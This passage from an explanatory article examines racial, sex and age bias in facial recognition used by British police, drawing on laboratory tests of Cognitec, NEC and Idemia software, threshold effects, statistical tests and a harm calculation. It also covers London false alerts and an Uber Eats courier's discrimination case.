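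Lighting cannot explain most of the gap in false positives, because the gap appears in well-lit portraits taken to official standards. A better camera would help the software match two photos of the same Nigerian woman, but it would not stop the software from matching her to a different Nigerian woman.

### Strangers who look alike

Strangers of the same sex, age and ancestry tend to resemble one another more than strangers picked at random. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that tested a leading commercial algorithm. False positives were about 100 times as common among pairs of people of the same sex, age and race as among random pairs.

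This explains why false matches usually stay within a group, but not why some groups have more of them. Polish men also look more like other Polish men than like Kenyan women, yet the software rarely confuses one Polish man with another. Faces may vary less in some populations, or the software may have learned to use the features that vary among Poles and ignore those that vary among Kenyans. Results from the Chinese algorithms support the second explanation, at least for East Asians. Their faces are the same whichever company's software compares them, so anatomy alone cannot explain why some software has a high false positive rate for them.

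Resemblance limits how well the software can tell people apart. Grother and colleagues report that identical twins produced false positives at every practical threshold. Other siblings and more distant relatives share fewer genes, but they probably also raise the false positive rate in a large database.

### One threshold for everybody

If similarity scores run a little higher in one group than in another, whether the two pictures show the same person or different people, a single threshold will produce more false positives and fewer false negatives in the first group. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere found this pattern when they ran four algorithms on mugshots of African American and white people.

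The threshold turns the difference in scores into unequal errors, though it does not cause that difference. Correcting the errors with a separate threshold for each group is difficult because police search for unknown people, and the system usually cannot choose a threshold according to who is in the picture. Police would first have to assign a race to every probe image or let software guess it. Grother and colleagues considered setting a different threshold for each person and rejected the idea.

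Many academic studies adjust the threshold for each group until all groups have the same false positive rate, then compare false negative rates. The largest gap between groups is in false positives, so these studies remove it without measuring it.

### Which fixes have worked?

Some companies have made their software more equal, so large gaps aren't inevitable. FAS looked at eight companies that had sent NIST at least four versions of their one-to-one software. It tracked how error rates changed for West Africans relative to East Europeans, women relative to men, and people over 65 relative to people aged 20 to 35. All three ratios tended to fall at Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. They rose at SenseTime, a Chinese company, and the other four had mixed results. Klare said NIST's tests had helped Rank One find and reduce differences between racial groups.

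Overall accuracy rose during these years, so the absolute gap usually shrank even where the ratio did not. If error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the gap falls from two percentage points to one, but one group's error rate is still twice the other's. The absolute gap matters more to the person searched for. The ratio still matters because errors become much more common with poor photographs, and the same ratio then affects many more people.

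The improvement at Cognitec, the British police's supplier, is typical. Its false match rate for West African women over 65, its worst group, fell nearly fourfold, from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But NIST sets the threshold to give an overall rate of 0.003%, so the rate for these women was still more than 150 times the overall rate.

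The gap has shrunk most in search algorithms. A one-to-one system compares only two faces, but a search algorithm can use the whole database to check whether a face resembles the probe image unusually closely or whether dozens of others resemble it nearly as much. This check requires no information about anyone's race. The six developers with no detectable gap in 2019 probably did something like this, because their algorithms' false positive rates also hardly changed as the database grew.

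Better photographs reduce false negatives but do little to reduce false positives. Other remedies are further from police use. Software that examines skin texture can tell identical twins apart, but it needs pictures far sharper than those in most databases. Iris patterns also differ between identical twins, and a 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that iris matching gave no more false positives within a demographic group than between groups. Cameras at a border gate can capture the face and iris together, but a doorbell camera can't, and police have few iris pictures to search.

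### Do the best results apply to police?

The industry mainly argues that the best algorithms have "undetectable" differences between groups, that errors are rare in absolute terms, and that important government agencies already use the best suppliers. Parker notes that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex on the 2019 mugshots. In one example, the rate was 0.01% for white men, 2.5 times that for Black men (0.025%) and ten times that for Black women (0.1%), but all three rates were low.

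The figures are right, but they are rates for a single comparison. At 0.1%, nearly every search of a million faces would return someone.

The claim of "undetectable" differences is also narrower than it sounds. The 2019 search tests that measured error rates by race and sex used mugshots of Black and white Americans aged 20 to 40, so they left out old people, who tend to have more false positives. In NIST's newer test, which covers adults from four regions, even the example with the smallest gaps had up to threefold differences, which are small for this software but detectable.

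Parker also argues that when police use no threshold in investigations, the software returns a full candidate list whoever is in the probe image, so a gap in its false positive rate does not change the list's length. Grother and colleagues agree, but add that the wrong faces would have higher scores when the search is for a Black woman. An officer who sees those scores may take the match more seriously.

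The best results also may not apply to the software police have bought. According to Parker, the six developers included suppliers to the FBI and to the US border agency's system for checking travellers. But NIST tests prototypes, which may never become products, and a customer may be running a much older version from the same supplier. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Britain's police database, the database used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, although the company had since released several updates. Biometric Update reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, used a Cognitec algorithm that they had licensed in 2011 and never updated. They have since replaced it.

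An algorithm's age makes a large difference. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. The algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave a strong match, and the two from 2014 failed to match the photographs. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk in itself and recommends contracts that let agencies replace them regularly.

NIST's 2019 study used no pictures from surveillance video or the internet, and the current demographic tests use portraits and border pictures. Accuracy falls quickly with even slightly worse images. FAS reports that the best algorithm for mugshots missed about one true match in 500 under good conditions. It missed about one in 30 when the probe image came from a kiosk camera and the database held visa photographs, even though people stand still in front of a kiosk.

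Bad images can also create false positives. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel picture that got a high similarity score against a larger picture of somebody else. False positives and false negatives both rise as a head turns away from the camera. An investigator who searches with a blurred still can get a stranger with a high score instead of no match.

It is less clear whether bad images widen the gap between groups. FAS says there is some evidence that they do, but researchers have no large collection of poor images labelled with each person's identity, age, sex and ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory's live tests come closer to street conditions, but 401 volunteers are too few to measure rare false matches precisely in each group.

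Parker wrote in 2020 that US police had used facial recognition for more than a decade without a known mistaken arrest. By March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people.

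## How does the match threshold change who is wrongly flagged?

Tests of the software behind Britain's national police database used the same photographs at different match thresholds. At one threshold, the software returned a false match in almost 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.1% for white women. At a stricter threshold, it returned no false matches for any group, but it missed Black men who were in the database 17% of the time.

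### How the laboratory tested the police software

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which police use to search the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The test used 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies that supply extras and from the police cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 white women and 86 white men. Staff photographed them in the style of a police mugshot, with a phone and with an ordinary camera, and the volunteers also took selfies.

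The laboratory added the volunteers' mugshots to about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. These were split equally among Asian, Black and white women and men, with about 30,000 of each, so no group had more potential lookalikes than another. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own picture in the database and 3,914 with it removed.

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
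|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

These are false positive identification rates (FPIR) by the demographic group of the person in the probe image. The searches for Black women mainly exposed other Black women to suspicion.

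At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, with a large difference between women and men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). NIST had found more false positives among old people, but its oldest group was over 65.

Newspapers reported that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio is much less reliable than the gap of nearly ten percentage points between the two rates, because the 0.1% rate for white women represents about one search. A second false match would have halved the ratio but barely changed the gap.

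The ratio is also a poor measure of how the harm changes with the threshold. When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio falls from about 100 to about five, but the gap between Black and white women grows from 10 percentage points to 57. A police force that looked only at the ratio could conclude that the lower threshold was fairer, even though that threshold would put far more innocent people of every group on candidate lists.

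The real database also holds some 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the test one. By NIST's rule for large databases, an FPIR of 0.1% against 180,000 faces becomes about 10% against 19 million, and an FPIR of 9.9% becomes nearly 100%. These are rough estimates, because the national database doesn't hold equal numbers from each group and Cognitec's software may not follow the rule exactly. But the test rates probably understate how often a real search at the same threshold returns somebody who looks similar.

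### The strictest setting missed more Black men

A higher threshold also loses true matches, and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell most for Black men.

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90.1% | 83.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
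| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software found nearly everyone who was in the database, but almost all the false matches involved Black and Asian people. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but misses were less equal than at 0.80, and the software missed Black men 17 times as often as Asian men.

Black women had more false matches than Black men at a threshold of 0.80 and fewer misses at 0.90. A single threshold produces this pattern when one group's similarity scores are higher. The differences were smallest overall at 0.85, where Black women had a false match in 1.2% of searches and the software still found at least 95% of every group.

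### Police chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the change

Police had some warning of the problem. The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before. They also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

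Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test. At that volume, searches producing a possible match would have dropped from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. The council's documents describe facial recognition as "a once effective tactic" that "returned results of limited benefit".

Forces had reason to worry about losing correct matches, because the right person scores lower when the probe image is a blurred CCTV still. A strict threshold therefore loses more true matches in police work than it did in the laboratory. But the figures of 56% and 14% include every search that returned anybody, whether or not it was the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 cut false matches from a third of searches to none and lost only about 8% of the true matches. To justify the reversal, police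 would need to know how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept racial and gender bias. That's a fair question about the software police had in 2024, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to all facial recognition, since newer software can find more people with fewer false matches.

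The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold police now use. The Home Office did say that, at that threshold, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. Of the thresholds in the laboratory's results, only those of 0.80 or lower reached 99%. Police therefore probably use a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where Black women had a false match in at least 9.9% of the test searches.

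More recent figures also suggest that the strict threshold has not come back. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, and attributes the number to police inspectors. The inspectors may have counted different searches from the council, so 74% and 56% aren't strictly comparable.

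### The Home Office's defence and the regulators' complaints

The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It relied mainly on operators and investigating officers to check the results, and on the rule that police must find other evidence before they act. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought new software and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

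By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. Nobody knows how many people they questioned after a wrong match.

Human review can reduce the number of false matches without making them equally common across groups. If operators reject 95% of false matches in every group, a group that starts with ten times as many will still have ten times as many after review. To close the gap, operators would have to be better at rejecting false matches for Black women than for white men. The laboratory did not test the operators.

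The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only a week before it responded publicly. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, said that oversight requires research to be published promptly.

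Several police and crime commissioners, the officials who hold local forces to account, were harsher. In a joint statement from their association, APCC (2025), they said police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". They knew of no case in which it had harmed anyone, but thought this was "more by luck than design".

The regulators have the stronger case on disclosure. The chiefs took the bias seriously enough to change the threshold in 2024, but the public could not read the results until more than a year later. Outsiders could not challenge the reversal while they did not know about the bias or the change.

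### The same test on NEC's software

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have used other software, made by NEC, for live searches. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software for the National Physical Laboratory with largely the same volunteers. The laboratory compared its 2022 street video of these volunteers with a watchlist of about 178,000 faces, far larger than police use, to produce enough errors to study.

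| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised people on the watchlist | False alerts per 1,000 walks by people not on it | Black volunteers with a false alert | Asian volunteers with a false alert | White volunteers with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4.8 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
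| 0.56 | 94% | 11.5 | 22 | 8 | 3 |

Mansfield found a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at match thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but not at 0.60 or above. He advised police to use at least 0.60 where they could.

False alerts are much rarer with a watchlist of normal size. Mansfield used searches with still photographs to estimate the rates for a London watchlist of 10,000. At 0.56, about one in 920 Black women passing the camera would trigger a false alert, compared with one in 5,800 white men. At 0.60, false alerts would be rare for everyone, but the estimates still differed by group: about one in 4,700 for Black women, one in 4,300 for Black men, and less than one in 10,000 for white men and women.

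Mansfield also judged NEC's retrospective searches equitable, because the right face came first in every search for someone in the database. That result measures how often the system misses people who are in the database, but not how often it wrongly matches people who aren't.

### The replacement from Idemia

The Home Office chose Idemia's software for a planned national face matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs as the Cognitec test and got much better results. On Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, wrong faces scored at most 3,051 and right faces at least 3,981, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

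Outside that range, the groups differed again. At a threshold of 2,010, Black women had a false match in 9.1% of searches and white women in 3.2%. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. With Cognitec's software, Black men had the most misses, so police can't assume that every product serves the same group worst.

The false match rates of Idemia's software differ much less between groups than those of Cognitec's, even at a threshold that allows some errors. At a threshold of 2,212, Idemia's software returned a false match in 2.0% of searches overall, 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's rates were 2.7% overall, 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. At these settings, Idemia's software also found every person who was in the database, while Cognitec's missed 1%.

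Whether the new algorithm shows statistically significant bias depends on the threshold. At 7,727, the differences by sex and ethnicity were statistically significant, and at 2,010 so was the difference by age. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", but the Home Office's own summary more carefully states that police can use the software at settings with no significant variation.

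In police searches, the scores for right and wrong faces may not be so clearly separated. The laboratory found the error-free range from the results for these particular photographs. A database 100 times larger would probably contain some wrong faces that scored above 3,051, and a blurred CCTV still could push the right face below 3,981. The volunteers also had all their pictures taken within a day or two, while custody photographs can be years old. Mansfield had already warned that the NEC test, which used the same pictures, could not measure the effects of ageing.

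It is unclear whether Idemia's software has replaced Cognitec's in police searches. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test Idemia's software in operation in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should enter service that year. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* describes the national service as still in development. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That suggests Cognitec's software was in use for at least part of the inspection.

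Police might also have reduced the bias by updating their software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that releases since version 5.5 had "significantly minimized bias", but gave no figures by demographic group.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The laboratory called a difference between groups statistically significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, was below 5%. It considered a system equitable if the differences between groups were not significant.

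Under this rule, a biased system is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With only five volunteers from each group, even a large difference could easily be due to chance, so almost any software would count as equitable. The laboratory recruited about 400 people partly to avoid this problem. That was enough to detect the large gaps in Cognitec's false positives at a threshold of 0.80, but not to rule out smaller ones.

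In one set of live results, NEC's software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff for significance, so the system counted as equitable. But these results are consistent with a true gap of zero to about 14 percentage points. They give some reason to suspect that the software works less well for Black women, and very little to think it works equally well.

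At a threshold of 0.60, six volunteers had a false alert. None of them was white, although white people made up 45% of the Asian, Black and white volunteers. If ethnicity made no difference, that would happen only about 3% of the time. This calculation proves little by itself, because it's easy to find an unlikely pattern by choosing what to compare after seeing the results. But the same pattern was clear at 0.58, where 15 volunteers had a false alert and none was white.

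Whether Idemia's false positive rates at a threshold of 2,010 differ significantly between groups depends on which groups are compared. The laboratory compared all six combinations of ethnicity and sex at once and found no significant difference (p = 0.068). Comparing only Black women with white women would have given a significant result, with a likely gap of between 1 and 11 percentage points. But those groups had the highest and lowest rates of the six, and picking out the two extremes exaggerates the evidence.

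The laboratory had good reasons not to treat every difference as bias. It compared people by sex, ethnicity and age, and in 20 comparisons where no real difference exists, about one will look statistically significant by chance. A very large test can make a real but trivial difference significant, so the laboratory also doesn't count a difference as bias if it would have no practical consequence for the people concerned.

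If a test finds no errors among n people, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For example, if 5% of Black women would trigger a false match at some threshold, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in 20. The zeros for Cognitec at 0.90 and for Idemia between 3,052 and 3,981 are good results, but they can't rule out a rate of a few percent among Black women.

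To show that a system treats two groups equally enough, a tester would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one. When errors are rare, this takes a lot of people. Showing that no more than 0.1% of Black women would trigger a false match would require testing about 3,000 Black women with no false matches.

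## How can equal error rates produce unequal harm?

A system with the same false positive rate for every group can still harm some groups far more than others. The rate is the chance of a mistake each time the system checks a face. Harm also depends on how often the system checks people from each group, whether anyone acts on a mistake, and what then happens to the person.

### Four factors multiplied together

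For any group, the expected harm from mistakes is roughly:

harm = people exposed × error rate × chance that someone acts on the error × cost when they do

Who is exposed to errors depends on how the system is used. A live system exposes everyone who walks past the camera, each time they pass. A retrospective search exposes people in the reference database. The relevant error rate is the false positive rate if a wrong match causes the harm, and the false negative rate if a failure to match does. The chance that someone acts on a result depends on the people who check it. The harm can range from a few seconds' delay to days in jail.

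Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people from one group and 10,000 from another, and one person in 5,000 triggers a false alert in both. The first group gets ten false alerts and the second gets two. Officers stop eight of the ten people and hold them for 30 minutes on average. They stop one of the two people from the second group and hold that person for five minutes. The first group loses 240 minutes and the second loses five, so the harm, measured in time lost, is 48 times as great even though the error rates are identical.

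More accurate software would still help. Halving the error rate for everyone would save the first group 120 minutes and the second group 2.5. But the first group would still lose 48 times as much time as the second, because the differences in exposure, stops and length of stop would remain. Only error-free software would remove this kind of harm without a change in how police use it.

The formula is a simplification. Measuring harm in minutes leaves out fear and humiliation, and a five-minute stop may be worse for someone police have stopped many times before. The factors can also affect each other, since officers who rarely see a false alert may be too ready to trust the next one.

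### When searches follow arrests

The National Physical Laboratory's report on the Cognitec software includes arrest and census figures for England and Wales, which allow a more realistic calculation. Suppose police run 100,000 searches for people who aren't in the database and whose ethnic mix matches that of people arrested in 2021/22. Suppose also that every group has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, and that each false candidate has the same ethnicity as the person in the probe image.

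| | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 4.0% | 9.3% | 81.7% |
| Arrests | 50,907 | 41,966 | 437,608 |
| Searches, out of 100,000 | 9,596 | 7,911 | 82,493 |
| False matches at an FPIR of 1% | 96 | 79 | 825 |
| False matches for each 1% of the population | 24 | 8.5 | 10 |

White people get most of the false matches because they are most of the population. Per head, Black people face about 2.4 times as many, even though the software is equally accurate for both groups. If the error rate were also twice as high for Black people, the ratio would be 4.8. For both groups to face the same number of false matches per head, the error rate for Black people would have to be about 0.4%, less than half the rate for white people.

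People who resemble those police often search for run a higher risk of being returned as false candidates, even if every search is justified and the mix of searches simply follows the mix of suspects. This is because a false candidate is, by definition, someone other than the person police are looking for.

A better objection is that the 2.4-fold difference is measured per head of population, although only people in the database can become false candidates. If the database has the same ethnic mix as the arrests, Black and white people in it face the same number of false matches per person, and the difference disappears. Comparing people within the database is fairer for judging the software, but comparing per head of population is better for judging the whole system's effect on Black people, because being in the database is part of the exposure.

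### What the laboratory found when it changed the mix

The laboratory made a similar calculation with the software's real, unequal error rates. For each search for a person who wasn't in the database, it recorded the ethnicity and sex of the wrong face that ranked first. It then reweighted the searches to represent three mixes of people. These are the results at a match threshold of 0.70, as shares of all the wrong faces.

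| People searched for | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 37% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Same mix as the census | 15% | 5% | 17% | 15% | 33% | 16% |
| Same mix as arrests | 9% | 16% | 4% | 27% | 14% | 29% |

Every row uses the same software and threshold, but the share of wrong faces belonging to Black women falls from 37% to 9%, and the share belonging to white men rises from 4% to 29%. The proportion of searches that return anybody also falls, from 34% to 13%, because most arrests are of white men, for whom the software gives few false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

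This is true if the baseline is equal numbers from each group, but no police force searches that way. The census mix is a better baseline. The laboratory's percentages imply that Black people would appear as false candidates about eight times as often per head as white people with the census mix, and about 12 times as often with the arrest mix. Most of the gap at this threshold is therefore already present with the census mix.

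The test database accounts for some of that gap. Only a third of its faces were white, so white people had fewer lookalikes than in a database that resembled the population or the arrests. Some searches for white people also returned an Asian or Black face. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, so the FPIR is 100% for all groups. Even then, with the arrest mix, Black people appeared about 4.5 times as often per head as white people, rather than 2.4 times. The simple calculation can therefore understate the gap, because it assumes that false candidates always share the ethnicity of the person in the probe image.

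The arrest mix also changes which sex is more affected. The Cognitec software did worst on Black women, but in these figures police arrested far fewer Black women (5,371) than Black men (45,536). In 100,000 searches with the arrest mix, the error rates at 0.70 would give about 700 false matches in searches for Black women and 2,300 in those for Black men, although the rate for the women is 2.7 times as high.

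At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate for Black women is so much higher that they would still have more false matches than Black men, about 100 compared with 34. Searches for Asian men would produce about 380, more than all the other groups together. These counts assume the laboratory's evenly mixed database, so they are not a forecast for the national one. A high error rate does limited damage in total when a group is rarely searched, but that does not reduce the harm to a Black woman who is falsely matched.

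### A year of false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition covers 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, which produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

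In the formula, exposure multiplied by the error rate came to ten people. The chance that an officer acted was 60%, and the stops took less than half an hour in total. By this measure, false alerts did very little harm.

BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. Campaigners called this "disturbing". The police force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

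A sample of ten can give a significant result if the imbalance is large enough. Whether this one does depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the published figures don't show. At least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about 5% of the time if half of those scanned were Black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were.

In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. Police put cameras in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city's average in 92 of 180 deployments in 2024, according to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025). Even so, it seems unlikely that half of the three million were Black, so chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance.

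Ten alerts are too few to show whether the software is worse at telling Black people apart or Black passers-by simply had more potential lookalikes on the watchlist. Either way, the risk was unequal. If a quarter of the faces scanned were Black, a Black passer-by had about a 1 in 94,000 chance of triggering a false alert, compared with about 1 in 1.1 million for anyone else.

More recent figures don't show whether the imbalance has continued. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 17 confirmed false alerts between January and 16 October but doesn't give the ethnicity of the people flagged. It also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If a third of those were mistakes, the number of false alerts would double.

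### Two ways to report the same mistakes

The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned but about one in 200 of the alerts. British Transport Police, who police the railways, had almost exactly the same rate of false alerts per face in a trial at London stations, but no correct alerts. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

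A large crowd keeps the false match rate per face low even if the cameras find nobody police want, as apparently happened with the first 330,000 faces at the stations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

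On 3 August 2026, Metropolitan Police cameras on Cricklewood Broadway scanned about 3,500 people and produced six alerts, one of them false. The false alert represented 0.028% of the faces scanned but 17% of the alerts.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, argues that the force chooses the measure that makes the technology look more accurate than it is. It cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. False alerts made up 0.08% of faces scanned, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong.

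The criticism was fair in 2020, when an officer who received an alert had good reason to doubt it. But the share of alerts that are false can mislead too. At the stations it was 100% because the only alert was a mistake. The rate per face helps someone decide whether to worry about walking past a camera, while the share of false alerts helps an officer decide whether to believe one. To work out the harm, it is better to start with the number of people wrongly flagged and break it down by group, which neither percentage does.

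### What a mistake costs

When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can enter a passcode. When an automatic border gate fails to match a traveller to a passport, the traveller usually has to queue for an officer. The wait can be unpleasant and occasionally means a missed connection, but the officer can check the passport in the ordinary way.

A courier who has to pass a face check to get work may have no such alternative. Pa Edrissa Manjang started delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019 and repeatedly had trouble with the app's checks, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. In 2021, the company removed him from the app and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs, according to his solicitors, Bates Wells.

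That October, Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, Personnel Today reports. He argued that the checks disadvantaged Black drivers because those drivers were less likely to pass. The commission, Britain's equality regulator, and a drivers' union paid for the case. The union argued that the number of selfies the app had requested from him amounted to racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

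Uber Eats asked the employment tribunal to throw out the claim. The company argued that Manjang had lost access because of human error, not the software, and that the error had nothing to do with his race, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). The judge refused the request. The two sides settled in March 2024, before a 17-day full hearing scheduled for that November, so the tribunal never decided whether the software was biased. Manjang received a payout and went back to working for the company.

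The case illustrates how the harm from errors differs between uses, though it can't establish how often such software fails Black couriers. If this kind of check rejects a selfie of the real account holder, the error is a false negative. Equal false positive rates, the main concern in police searches, would not have helped Manjang. If Uber was right about human error, the fault lay in how people acted on the results, but he lost the same work either way.

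A low average error rate can also hide this sort of harm. If a check wrongly fails one time in 200 and the failures are spread evenly, a courier who takes two checks a day can expect a failure about every 100 days, which is a nuisance. But someone with a poor stored photograph, or a face the software handles badly, may fail repeatedly while nearly everyone else passes. If the company removes people after repeated mismatches, a few couriers suffer almost all the harm.

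The harm done by a police stop also varies. In February 2024, a live facial recognition camera in London wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to South East Londoner. That was longer than the combined length of all six stops that followed false alerts in the later year covered by the annual report. A police force could therefore reduce the harm considerably by changing how officers treat people after an alert, even if the software stayed the same.

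How much harm a wrong match does also depends on the purpose of the search. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) sorts searches of government databases such as passport records by risk to innocent people. Gikay is a law lecturer at Brunel University who supports regulated police use and opposes a ban. Searches for missing, injured or dead people are in the lowest category, because a wrong match doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. Searches over serious crimes such as murder come next, and searches over petty offences are in the highest category.

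Ranking petty offences above murder makes sense only as a comparison of risk with benefit. A person wrongly suspected of murder probably has much more to lose, but catching a murderer can justify a risk that catching someone for a minor public order offence cannot. Gikay also argues that restricting live deployments to serious offences would mean fewer deployments and so fewer mistakes. That would expose fewer people without changing the error rate.

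## Who is in the databases and in front of the cameras?

Police databases mostly hold the faces of people police have arrested, and in England and Wales many of those people have no conviction. In South Wales, officers using a phone app have scanned Black and Asian people about four times as often per resident as everyone else. In London, just over half of the live deployments in 2024 were in areas with more Black residents than the city's average. Crime patterns probably explain some of this, but the published figures don't show how much.

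### How arrest photographs enter the database

When police in England and Wales arrest someone, they normally photograph the person at the police station. Whether or not the person is later charged, the force keeps the photograph in its own custody system and sends a copy to the Police National Database, where other forces can search it.

A group that police arrest more often takes up more of the database than its share of the population. The arrest figures for 2021/22 imply that police photographed Black people at about 2.4 times the rate of white people. Differences in offending, in where officers patrol and in whom they stop may each account for some of this gap, but the photographs don't show which of them do.

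The databases also reflect past arrest patterns because they keep old photographs. If police began arresting every group at the same rate tomorrow, the databases would stay unequal until police deleted the earlier photographs or new ones far outnumbered them.

Accurate searches can make the imbalance worse. Suppose cameras film two shoplifters, and police have a photograph of only one, from an arrest years ago. A search can identify only that person, whom police then arrest again and photograph. The newer photograph makes the next search more likely to succeed. The other shoplifter stays unidentified, although both did the same thing.

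The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) warns that some Scottish custody pictures are so poor that searches may miss people who are in the database.

Geography adds to the imbalance. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* (Wilding and Milmo) reports that British police ran just over 85,000 searches in 2022. The Metropolitan Police ran 24,677 of them, or 29%, although London has only about 13% of the UK's population. The person in a probe image is more likely to be Black in London than elsewhere in the country, so more of the false matches will fall on Black people, even if each force chooses its searches fairly.

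### Photographs of people without convictions

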